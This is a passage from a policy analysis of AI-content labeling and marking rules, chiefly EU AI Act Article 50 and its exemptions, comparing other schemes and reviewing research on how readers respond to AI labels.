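The provider has to make these judgments, usually through software and without knowing what a picture is about. When one system can make both minor and substantial changes, the European Commission exempts only the minor ones, so the provider must tell them apart. The simplest way is to go by the tool the user picks, never marking red-eye removal and always marking object removal. This rule would be predictable, but the same tool can remove a coffee cup from a photo of a desk or a witness from a photo of a crime scene. A provider could instead have a second AI system judge whether the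 meaning has changed, but would then have to decide how sensitive to make it.

Providers could also mark every edit, but customers who dislike marks might then switch to a competitor that interprets "standard editing" more broadly. Nobody has documented this kind of competition yet.

### One photograph, four exempt edits

Suppose our newspaper has a genuine photograph of a charity collection at the town hall. A property developer is handing the mayor an envelope of cash. A collection box is at the left edge of the picture, and guests and a banner with the charity's name are behind the two men. The newspaper makes four edits with AI tools.

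| Step | Edit | Closest exempt example | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trim the left edge | Minor cropping | The collection box is gone |
| 2 | Blur everything behind the two men | Obscuring a background | The guests and the banner are unrecognizable |
| 3 | Darken the picture a little | Lightening or darkening | Afternoon looks like evening |
| 4 | Widen the picture to fit the website | Filling in pixels for a different format | Bare wall appears where the box stood |

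The edited photograph shows the mayor taking cash from a developer in a dim, apparently private place. Each edit resembles one that the Commission exempts, and the software generated only a strip of wall. But most people would say the edits completely changed the photograph's meaning.

Whether the final picture needs a mark depends on what a court compares it with. The second exception refers to alterations of "the input data provided by the deployer". If the newspaper uploads the photograph once and makes all four edits in one program, the input is the original, and the change in meaning is obvious. Steps 1 and 4 together also replace an object with a piece of wall, and the Commission lists such replacements among the edits that need a mark when they change the meaning. If the newspaper instead saves the picture after each step and opens it in another company's app, the input at step 4 is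 a dark, blurred picture with no collection box, and widening it changes almost nothing. The Commission's explanation of the two exceptions doesn't address a series of edits like this.

A regulator could hold responsible the provider whose app made the edit that changed the meaning, but the newspaper could get around this by reordering its edits. Here that edit might be step 2, because after the box had gone, the banner was the last clue that this was a charity event. If the newspaper blurred the background first, the crop would remove the last clue instead. The newspaper could then crop by hand, so the decisive edit would involve no AI and the AI edits would all look routine.

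A numerical limit would have the same problem unless it specified the starting point. If a law exempted any edit that changes less than 5% of the pixels, ten edits of 4% each could alter 40% of the picture. The limit would have to apply to the total change from the original, which someone would need to have kept. The European Commission says Article 50 doesn't require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

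The newspaper's own duty to label deepfakes is harder to avoid in this way. The Commission wants deployers to assess "as a whole" whether content would falsely appear authentic or truthful, and a newspaper that made all four edits can compare the first version with the last. The Commission allows insignificant changes, such as removing a passerby from the background, but says that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect whether people perceive the image as authentic and truthful. On this reading, the final picture of the mayor probably needs a label.

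The newspaper could still argue that the picture is not "AI-manipulated" if no single AI edit went beyond standard editing. The Commission treats content as manipulated for the marking duty only if the AI changes go beyond standard editing, and it refers to that explanation when it defines deepfakes. I expect this argument to fail, because it would defeat the purpose of assessing the picture as a whole, but no court has ruled on it. Either way, an inspector would have to find the picture without the help of a mark.

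### How legislators describe the amount of AI

Other legislators have struggled with the same question. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 legislative documents from January 2022 to early January 2025. Forty-two came from the US Congress or 18 US states, and the other was the EU AI Act. Only seven became law, and most of the rest expired when a legislative session ended, so the counts reflect how legislators draft more than what companies have to do.

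| What content the document covers | Documents |
|---|---|
| Content made or changed with any use of AI | 17 |
| Only content that AI has substantially changed or produced, often with no definition of "substantially" | 8 |
| Only substantial changes, defined by whether they alter the meaning people take from the content | 5 |
| Only substantial changes, defined by whether fake content appears real | 10 |
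| Not defined | 3 |

Of the 43 documents, 23 depend on how much AI changed the content or what effect the change had. Fifteen define the effect that counts. Fábrega and colleagues call the other eight "quantitative", but neither of the two they quote specifies an amount. A federal bill called the COPIED Act covered content that AI had "significantly modified", and a Wisconsin law covers content "substantially produced in whole or in part" with AI.

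The 17 documents that cover any use of AI are the hardest to evade by arguing about degree, but they are also the broadest. Fábrega and colleagues point out that ordinary spell-checkers often use AI, and that phone cameras routinely use it to adjust brightness, sometimes without the user knowing. If a court applied such a law literally, almost every photograph taken on a recent phone would need a label, and the label would not help anyone identify the doctored ones.

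The other definitions would treat that picture differently. A federal bill, S 2691, covered AI use that "materially alters the meaning or significance" a reasonable person would take from the content. The picture would very likely meet this test. It would probably also meet California's test for political advertisements, which is whether AI content would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". Under Wisconsin's wording, the newspaper could argue that a camera produced almost all of the picture and that AI contributed only some blur and a strip of wall.

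Fábrega and colleagues note that tests based on false appearance don't cover obviously fake content, even if it does serious harm, as with pornographic deepfakes that nobody takes for real. A legislator who mainly wants to prevent deception may accept that gap and deal with the harm from obvious fakes in a separate law.

### Grades of AI label

One way to handle words of degree is to give the label degrees as well, so that a retouched photograph doesn't carry the same label as a wholly invented one. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues against having only one label, using the example of an artist who makes a first sketch with an image generator and then paints over it by hand. Software may classify the whole work as AI-generated if the generator's watermark survives, but the work may pass as entirely human if the paint destroys the watermark. Neither result reflects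 how the artist made it.

Successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice treated degrees of AI involvement differently. The first draft, from December 2025, required deployers to sort content into two classes. "Fully AI-generated" content was made entirely by an AI system, without authentic human-made material. "AI-assisted" content had contributions from both people and AI, with the AI affecting something important, such as the meaning or the emotional tone. The draft's examples of the second class included quite small changes, such as beauty filters that change a person's apparent age and noise removal that makes an interview seem to have taken place somewhere else.

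In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced that the drafters had "completely removed" the two classes as part of a simpler and more flexible approach. The final Code in June did not restore the duty to classify. But according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), two of the three free icons again distinguish grades, now called "generated" and "modified". The third, a basic icon, shows only that AI was involved.

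One reason for the return of words of degree is that people in user tests recognized the basic icon better when it came with a word such as "modified", according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The Code encourages signatories to add this information but doesn't require it, so a publisher who prefers not to choose such a word can use the basic icon alone.

PayTechLaw's *AI Act* sets out when each icon applies. "AI GENERATED" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. "AI MODIFIED" is for existing human-made content that AI has partly changed. Many works fit neither description. If an AI system drafts an article and a reporter rewrites half of it, the article doesn't qualify as "AI GENERATED", because it has human-created elements, or as "AI MODIFIED", because it didn't start as human-made content. It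 gets the basic icon, or no label if the reporter's work counts as human review and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Our newspaper's council summary has changed grade. In December 2025, the first draft of the Code listed AI summaries of human-written text under the lower grade, "AI-assisted". The summary would now get the higher grade, "AI GENERATED", for which PayTechLaw gives AI-generated news summaries as an example. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the icon categories also leave open how much AI involvement should trigger a label, and suggests that cases such as face-swapping and background extension need finer categories than "real" and "fake".

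A publisher can easily qualify for a lower-grade label. Suppose the newspaper wants a false picture of the mayor taking a bribe and is willing to label it. If it types a prompt into an image generator, the result should carry "AI GENERATED". If it uploads a real photograph of the town hall and has the same software add the mayor, the developer and the cash, the result should carry "AI MODIFIED", even though the two pictures could be almost identical.

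The lower grade brings no legal advantage, because both icons disclose the same thing under Article 50(4). Its value depends on the audience. If readers avoid "generated" content more than "modified" content, publishers have an incentive to use the lower grade, and the incentive grows with the size of that difference.

Adding a lower grade can also keep a label on some content that would otherwise escape it. In the earlier crossing model, with 100 articles, a line at 50, a label that costs €100 and rewriting at €4 per point, 25 articles crossed the line and 25 kept the label. Suppose the law instead has two grades, "modified" for scores between 50 and 80, which costs the publisher €60, and "generated" above 80, which costs €100. Avoiding the "modified" label saves only €60, so the publisher rewrites just the 15 articles nearest the line to cross it. Moving from "generated" to "modified" saves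 €40, so the publisher rewrites another ten articles to bring them down to 80. Now 35 articles carry a label, ten more than before, but ten of the 35 have a milder label than their original scores required.

This depends on rewriting being fairly expensive. At €0.50 per point, every article would still escape both grades.

### Who picks the grade

In spring 2024 Meta began labeling images on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" when it found standard AI signals in the file or when the person posting said they had used AI. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had corrected slightly with an AI tool. In July Meta changed the wording to the vaguer "AI info". In September it moved the label into the post's menu for images that had only been edited with AI tools, but kept it in plain view for AI-generated images.

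On Meta's platforms, the editing software often determines the grade, because it writes the signal that Meta reads. Removing a speck of dust with an AI tool may add a signal to the photo, while removing it with an older tool does not. The lower grade is a large advantage because its label appears in a menu that few people open.

Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who publish books through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations. If an AI tool created the content, Amazon counts it as AI-generated even if the author edited it substantially afterward. If the author wrote the content and used AI to edit or refine it, Amazon counts it as AI-assisted and the author doesn't have to disclose it. Amazon did not show these disclosures to shoppers when it introduced the rule.

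Amazon's distinction depends on whether the author or AI wrote the first draft, which only the author knows. An author who has AI draft a novel and then rewrites nearly every sentence has to declare it. One who writes a clumsy draft and has AI improve nearly every sentence can call the book AI-assisted, even though it may contain far more machine-written prose than the first.

Germani and Spitale describe a book that would be hard to place in any of these schemes. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici published *Hypnocracy* under an invented name, then revealed that he had combined passages from ChatGPT and Claude with his own writing. He said it was impossible to tell who had written what. Under Amazon's rule, the machine-written passages would make it a book with AI-generated text. Neither of the graded EU icons fits it. If Colamedici's editing counts as human review, Article 50(4) would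 not require a label.

Steam, the computer game store run by Valve, uses a written description instead of a grade. Since January 2024, developers have had to state on a form whether they used AI to make content in advance or the game generates it while people play. Much of what they write appears on the game's store page. In January 2026, Valve clarified that the form covers content players see or hear, such as artwork, sound and story, not tools that only make developers more efficient. A description can give more detail than an icon, but a developer can write "we used AI tools to support our artists" whether the tools were used for one background texture or for every character in the game.

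India's rules also consider the editor's purpose. The 2026 amendment excludes "routine or good-faith" editing, such as color adjustment and noise reduction, as long as the edit does not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the underlying material. The word "context" fits the photograph of the mayor, because the newspaper removed the context. The word "underlying" also gives a regulator some basis for comparing the final version with the original. Good faith is harder to establish, because an editor can always claim a practical reason for the change, such as fitting the picture on the page.

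| Scheme | Who picks | What the lower grade is worth |
|---|---|---|
| EU icons | The deployer | A milder word, with the same legal effect |
| Meta | Editing software, or the person posting | The label moves from plain view into a menu |
| Amazon books | The author | No declaration |
| Steam | The developer, in its own words | No disclosure for tools that only improve efficiency |
| India | The service, and the uploader on large platforms | No label |

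In four of the five schemes, someone who benefits from the lower grade can choose it, and on Meta's platforms the person posting can influence the grade by using different software. People gain the least from a lower grade under the EU icon scheme. Under Amazon's and India's rules, the lower grade requires no disclosure, so an author or uploader has as much reason to dispute the grade as to dispute whether the rule applies.

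## Exemptions for human review, art and private use

Some exemptions depend on circumstances such as whether an editor checked the content or whether the person who made it was at work at the time, rather than on how much AI went into it.

Suppose two newspapers publish the same AI-written article about the council's budget, but only the first has an editor check the figures against the budget before publication. Under Article 50, only the second has to label the article. Because the texts are identical, an inspector can't tell by reading or testing them which one was reviewed. The inspector has to ask the publishers, and both know that claiming a review avoids the label.

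In the crossing model, c is normally the cost of having an editor carry out the check. If nobody verifies the publisher's claim that an editor did so, c is only the cost of making that claim, which is close to zero.

### Ingredients that firms declare safe

US food law has had an exemption of this kind since 1958, when Congress began requiring FDA approval for new food additives. Substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, don't need approval. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), Congress intended the exemption for common ingredients such as oil and vinegar.

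A firm may decide for itself that its substance is generally recognized as safe and start selling it without telling the FDA, even though the conditions look strict. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* explains that there must be a reasonable certainty of no harm, the same standard as for food additives. The safety data must also be public, and qualified experts must generally accept the conclusion that the substance is safe.

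Since 1998, firms that conclude a substance is safe have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice, and by March 2025 the agency had filed 1,309. It had no questions about 961, found an insufficient basis for 23, and stopped evaluating 231 at the firm's request. The other 94 were pending. Firms therefore withdrew about ten times as many notices as the FDA rejected, and a firm that withdrew a notice could still sell the substance based on its own conclusion. The FDA doesn't know how many substances firms have declared safe without a notice, but it assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 in its analysis.

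According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, an employee of the manufacturer made 22% of 451 such safety decisions between 1997 and 2012, and an employee of a consulting firm picked by the manufacturer made another 13%. Expert panels made nearly all the rest, but the industry side chose the panelists, and at least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels. These ties don't prove that any substance is unsafe, but they mean that hardly anyone without a connection to the manufacturer had examined whether the substances were safe.

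In *Food Safety* (2010), GAO, the federal auditor, found that the FDA generally knew nothing about substances that firms had not notified it of, and had not monitored how firms reached their conclusions. GAO recommended that firms be required to submit basic information, and that the FDA check their decisions through random audits or other means. It closed the second recommendation after the FDA published guidance on how firms should document their decisions, although publishing guidance is not the same as checking those decisions. The first recommendation is still open. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the FDA had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

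In August 2026 the FDA proposed to require notices for food ingredients that firms consider "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), with some exceptions. Firms could still decide for themselves whether a substance is GRAS, and could sell it before sending the notice or while the FDA evaluated it (Henderson, 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). A firm that withdrew its notice would no longer meet the requirement. The comment period runs until early December, and firms would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect.

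Ronholm (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, objects that a failure to notify would only count as a factor in later reviews and not trigger immediate action. The law firm AGG, in *Self-GRAS No More?*, expects a significant legal challenge.

The EU's text exemption resembles the American system before this reform. A publisher decides for itself whether its review was good enough and notifies nobody, so regulators can't count the AI articles that run without a label. The stakes are lower, since an unreviewed council summary is unlikely to cause physical harm.

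### What counts as human review

The exemption for AI text requires human review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility. The European Commission interprets the first condition strictly. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor exercises real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking doesn't qualify, and neither does automated review, merely having an editorial policy, or quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. In one of the Commission's examples, articles need a label because one AI system writes them, a second edits them, and a person then only glances over the grammar.

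Media companies may have an easier route, because the Commission lets them rely on their existing editorial processes and standards. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code makes a similar concession to media companies that sign it. But some newsrooms have always run weather and sports briefs that no editor reads closely. If such a newsroom claimed to be following its existing process, a regulator could reply that cursory approval never counts, and the Commission's text supports both arguments.

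The second condition is that a person or company holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission wants their name and contact details to be easy to find, and accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place for them. It doesn't accept the terms as a place for the AI label, because people often don't read them. A reader of an unlabeled council summary could look up who is responsible for it, but would have no particular reason to, since nothing on the page mentions AI.

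The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. If an editor approves the summary and an AI tool then rewrites the opening to improve its search ranking, the summary needs a label. The newspaper can avoid the label by running the tool first and having the editor check the result, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. That is harder for a website that uses AI to rewrite each article for each reader, because no editor can approve every version in advance.

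### What a review costs

The Commission doesn't list the documents that would prove a review. A useful record would contain the AI draft, the version the editor approved and the version the newspaper published. It would also name the editor, show when they opened and approved the text, and list the facts they checked with a source for each. An inspector could compare the approved and published versions to find changes made after approval. Comparing the draft with the approved version would reveal less, because a careful editor may find nothing to correct.

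A rough calculation shows what human review would cost a site that publishes a hundred AI articles a day. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found that articles in a large sample from US newspapers averaged 787 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or roughly 590 words. The FDA assumed a reading speed of 200 to 250 words a minute when it estimated how long food companies would need to read its proposed rule. At the middle of that range, an editor needs 2.6 minutes to read each article. The table also assumes that an editor costs €30 an hour and takes three minutes to check a fact.

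| What the editor does | Time per article | Time per day | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | €0.04 |
| Reads the article once | 2.6 minutes | 4.4 hours | €1.31 |
| Reads it and checks five facts | 17.6 minutes | 29 hours | €8.81 |

Only the review in the last row would clearly meet the Commission's minimum, and it takes about four full-time editors. If a label costs the publisher €100 per article, as in the earlier examples, even this full review is worth paying for. But if each article earns only €3 from advertising, the review costs almost three times that. A publisher in that position has to accept the label, stop publishing the articles or pretend to review them.

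Recorded approval times would expose the most obvious fake reviews, since nobody can read a hundred articles in eight minutes. A publisher could get around this by having software spread the approvals over the day. An inspector would probably learn more by picking ten articles and checking their facts. One missed error proves little, but an editor who supposedly checked all ten would have trouble explaining several invented quotations.

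### Translations

The Commission exempts AI translations from the provider's marking duty, but it lists a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that may be published without a label. If the exemption from labeling depends on that review, an unreviewed translation about a matter of public interest needs a label.

These two positions can be reconciled. The exception for standard editing applies to marks under Article 50(2), but the labeling duty for text has no such exception. A translation service usually can't know whether its customer is translating a menu or a report on the council's budget, but the newspaper knows and can have someone who speaks both languages check the result.

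A publisher could still argue that a text AI has only translated is not "manipulated" and never needed a label. The stricter interpretation, that translation counts as manipulation, is more plausible because otherwise the review in the Commission's example would make no legal difference.

But it would be hard to enforce. The translation doesn't have to carry a mark, and detection software may not recognize it. Russell and colleagues used AI to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the results through a detector. The translations received lower AI scores than the originals, and translations of human-written articles generally still passed as human. If the newspaper has AI translate a reporter's article and nobody checks the translation, the detector will probably classify it as human-written.

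### How often publishers and authors disclose AI use

Newspapers and academic journals offer some evidence of what happens when those who produce a text largely decide whether to disclose AI use.

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about 9% of them as partly or entirely AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

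Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but false alarms can't explain much of this result. The detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone used ChatGPT. At that rate, fewer than 190 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes. The detector is less reliable at measuring how much of an article AI wrote. A second detector gave the same label to 98% of the articles Pangram labeled "human-written" but only 78% of those it labeled "AI-generated", probably because the two treat mixed texts differently.

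Pangram also can't detect whether an editor checked an article, so some of the 193 articles without a disclosure could have qualified for the exemption if the EU's rules had applied. But when the researchers checked facts, they found made-up claims in 41 of 100 articles flagged as AI-generated and five of 100 classed as human-written. The errors included fabricated quotations and wrong statistics, which a proper fact-check should often have caught.

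An editor may also review AI text without knowing it. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles in the summer of 2025. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors. If an editor at an EU newspaper carefully checks a guest's column, the column can run without a label even if AI wrote half of it and nobody at the newspaper knows.

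He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use. From word patterns in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers, they estimated that AI writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but their estimate of AI use was then about 40 times as high.

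The 40-to-1 ratio doesn't mean that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule. He and Bu's method estimates AI use across groups of papers and can't distinguish AI-polished grammar from AI-written paragraphs. They searched the methods and acknowledgments sections for disclosures, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers may predate it.

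Authors may also not realize they have anything to disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions. The rules are also often vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found policies at 35 of 65 computer science conferences. AAAI and IEEE, two of the field's main societies, tell authors to disclose any use of generative AI but offer little guidance on when and where. None of the four societies in the study specifies what details to disclose.

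Both studies suggest that readers aren't told about most AI use when disclosure is voluntary or rules are lightly enforced. Neither documents anyone using a legal exemption to avoid a label. The newspaper articles predate Article 50 and come from a country without a similar labeling duty, and journals set their own policies.

### Art, satire and advertisements

Deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need a label, but the deployer only has to disclose the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film might mention an actor's AI-made younger face in the opening titles instead of showing an icon beside it throughout.

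The European Commission defines creative works as those that involve creative choices, which could include almost any advertisement. The main limit is the word "evidently", which means the audience must be able to recognize what kind of work it is, for example from its style or where it appears. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the Commission wants it treated as informative, so the ordinary label applies.

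Suppose a newspaper has an AI picture of the mayor stuffing banknotes into the town hall's letterbox. The picture needs an ordinary label on the news page, but the lighter label may be enough in the satire column, beside a joke about parking fees. However, readers also learn from the column that the mayor voted to raise those fees. If that makes the column informative, most political satire would lose the lighter treatment. The Commission is unlikely to intend this, because one of its examples of satire is a manipulated image that mocks a politician's policy decisions.

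Advertisers have more room to claim the lighter regime. The Commission denies it to content that is *exclusively* informative or commercial, but says that some, but not all, advertisements may qualify as creative or fictional. A video in which a realistic synthetic influencer only tests a sponsored blender needs the ordinary label. The advertiser could add a fictional family feud and argue that the video is now a short comedy. The Commission says that the informative side of a mixed work prevails over the creative side, but doesn't say the same about the commercial side.

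An advertiser wouldn't gain much by redesigning an advertisement to qualify for the art exemption, since viewers must still be told about the AI no later than when they first see the advertisement. Redesigning it makes more sense if the content then no longer counts as a deepfake, as in the Commission's example of mice arguing about cheese.

### Private users and closed workplaces

The AI Act's exclusion for "purely personal, non-professional" activity depends on what counts as professional. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money, so an influencer with steady sponsorship has to label deepfakes, while a hobbyist does not. Audience size isn't part of this test, so a hobbyist could leave a fake video of a mayor unlabeled even if it reached more people than a local newspaper.

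Unpaid political work is harder to classify. If a volunteer makes a deepfake on a party's behalf, the party must label it. But if the party only tells its supporters to "get creative" and shares the best results, each supporter may claim to have acted privately. A regulator could answer that even unpaid campaigning is not "purely personal".

The newspaper could try something similar by inviting readers to send in pictures of the mayor. If it only publishes what they send, it may count as a distributor with no duty under Article 50, although other laws or professional codes may require it to add a label. If it tells readers which AI tool to use and what to depict, it looks more like the party controlling their use of AI.

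Under the industrial exemption, which concerns marks rather than labels, a provider doesn't have to mark strictly technical output, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. The output must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer, and there must be safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The exemption doesn't cover AI systems for consumers or the general public.

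The exemption for internal text is harder to exploit than one that depends only on what the provider calls its product. A provider could sell an ordinary writing tool as an "internal documentation" system to avoid marking its output, but it would have to restrict who can use the text and keep it inside the company. The tool would then be of little use to customers who want to publish the text. An employee is more likely to cause a problem by copying an unmarked paragraph into a press release.

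### Unlabeled files in China

Under China's labeling Measures, users can ask an AI service for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it. A film studio may legitimately want clean footage for editing, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can accept the same terms. If accepting them takes one click, getting the file takes almost no effort. But the user remains responsible for labeling it, so publishing it unlabeled can still be a violation.

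The service must keep its log for at least six months, so if a fake video causes trouble, investigators can ask who requested the unlabeled file. The EU's text exemption and private GRAS decisions don't automatically give them such a record. A user could still wait seven months before posting the video, by which time the service may have deleted the record. A longer retention period would help, but the service would also have to store more information about the many users with innocent reasons for requesting unlabeled files.

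### The case for the exemptions

Press freedom is one reason not to require a label on every text written with any help from AI. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would need to see newspapers' drafts and working notes, which might identify confidential sources. The exemption for reviewed text has the same problem, because a detailed record of a fact-check can also identify sources. A newspaper could reduce the risk by showing inspectors who reviewed an article and when, but withholding the names of sources.

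The exclusion for private use protects people in a similar way. Without it, a family that made a deepfake of a grandfather for a Christmas card could have to label it. The exclusion is harder to defend for a video that strangers watch two million times, but a limit based on audience size would be difficult too, because people often can't predict what will spread and the duty to label might begin only after most viewers had seen the video.

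Editorial responsibility also gives readers someone to hold accountable. If the council summary wrongly accuses a developer of bribery, the developer can find out who answers for it. A "Made with AI" label wouldn't identify anyone or indicate whether the accusation is true.

The exemption can also improve articles by giving publishers a financial reason to check them. If the newspaper had to label all its AI summaries, reviewed or not, a review would not save it the €100 that a label costs. With the exemption, it can spend €8.81 on a full review and avoid the label. Readers no longer learn that AI wrote the summary, but an editor has checked its facts, which is a real change much like the reformulated cereal in Chile. When a label would cost less than €8.81, the exemption gives a publisher no financial reason to pay for the full review.

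## What people conclude from a label and from its absence

Readers draw their own conclusions from the presence or absence of a label, without seeing the drafts, the editor's checks or the exemption that a publisher relied on.

People who see a label may want to know how the content was made, whether it is true, or whether it could mislead them, and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An AI-drawn chart of a council's budget can have every figure right. An AI video of a mayor speaking the exact words in the meeting minutes reports those words accurately but misleads anyone who takes it for a recording. A genuine photograph of a charity collection is misleading if its caption says it shows bribery, even though no AI was used.

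An AI label covers only how the content was made. The Code likewise describes the purpose of labels as informing people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. But the Commission's web page on the EU icons, which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces, also says the labeling duty reduces "the risk of misinformation". Labels can reduce that risk only if people judge content better once they know AI was involved.

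The same page recommends the "AI MODIFIED" icon both for a photograph with a politician's face swapped in and for a photograph of an empty apartment that AI has furnished. The think tank interface objected in its *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake.

### What people take the words to mean

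In 2023 Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested how people understand different label wordings. Participants correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with the use of AI. They took "deepfake" and plain "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues then compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. As *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes their results, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on people's willingness to engage with the posts. Labels that mentioned the potential to mislead discouraged sharing more. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake therefore has to judge whether it is misleading, which it doesn't have to do to apply an AI label.

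People also read more into "AI-generated" than the publisher may have meant. In a 2024 experiment on news headlines, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label lowered trust even in true headlines and in headlines written by people, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. Labeling a headline false lowered trust about three times as much. People also reacted better to AI news images when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money, according to a study by Li and Lu described in *Unspectacular Feed*.

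The Commission tested the EU icons with users in several member states, measuring whether people noticed, recognized, understood and trusted each design, and how authentic they found the content. Freshfields reports that all the designs were easy to notice and that adding a word significantly improved noticeability and clarity. The Code gives no sample size or effect sizes, though it states that the full study will be made public. The published results don't show whether people who understood the icon became better at telling true content from false.

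Icons also performed poorly in MediaScience's research on American video advertisements. TV Technology's *Study* reports that viewers' awareness that AI had made the advertisement rose 28% with a text disclaimer in the first three seconds and 36% with one that ran throughout. An icon was the least effective design, although 42% of respondents preferred it. An advertiser who wanted to comply with a labeling rule without attracting attention would also prefer an icon.

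### How much a label costs the item that carries it

Experiments disagree about how much people mark down labeled content, partly because they measure different things.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults, who read a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label rated the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. Whether the article argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference.

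In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 1,600 Americans each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an AI system had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they intended to share it.

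Both studies found that a label barely affects what people think about the policy, but their results on perceived accuracy differ. This difference may be because readers can weigh an argument for themselves but have to take the facts in a news article on trust. If so, a label gives little protection against AI propaganda that relies on argument.

Disclosing AI use hurts people's opinion of the person who used it more clearly than their opinion of the work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, even when participants had already suspected the AI use. It also cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were described as AI-generated. But MediaScience found that labels made no significant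 difference to how much viewers liked an advertisement or whether they chose the brand.

In the crossing model, the cost of the label, L, may be close to zero for an advertiser selling blenders and substantial for a novelist or a painter, so novelists and painters have more reason than advertisers to avoid it.

L also depends on what surrounds the item. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb host profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If so, a label would lower trust less on a site where everything carries one than in an ordinary news feed.

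### What labels do to unlabeled items

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines can make people trust the unmarked ones more. In one of their experiments, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a "false" stamp, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. If fact-checkers have stamped some headlines, readers may assume that they checked the rest and found nothing wrong.

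That inference is reasonable for a fact-checking label. An AI label doesn't come from a fact-checker, so its absence shouldn't count as evidence about whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people still make the same inference when an AI label is missing.

The researchers recruited 1,354 people, about half from the US and half from the EU. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and decided whether each post's claim was true. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. The second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For the third group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled one in three images.

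The results mostly fit the idea that people took the label to mean "false". In that case, participants who saw labels should have judged false claims with AI images better and true ones worse. If labels had instead made people think harder, those participants should have judged all the posts better, or at least all the labeled ones.

- **False claims with AI images:** participants correctly rejected 84.9% when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
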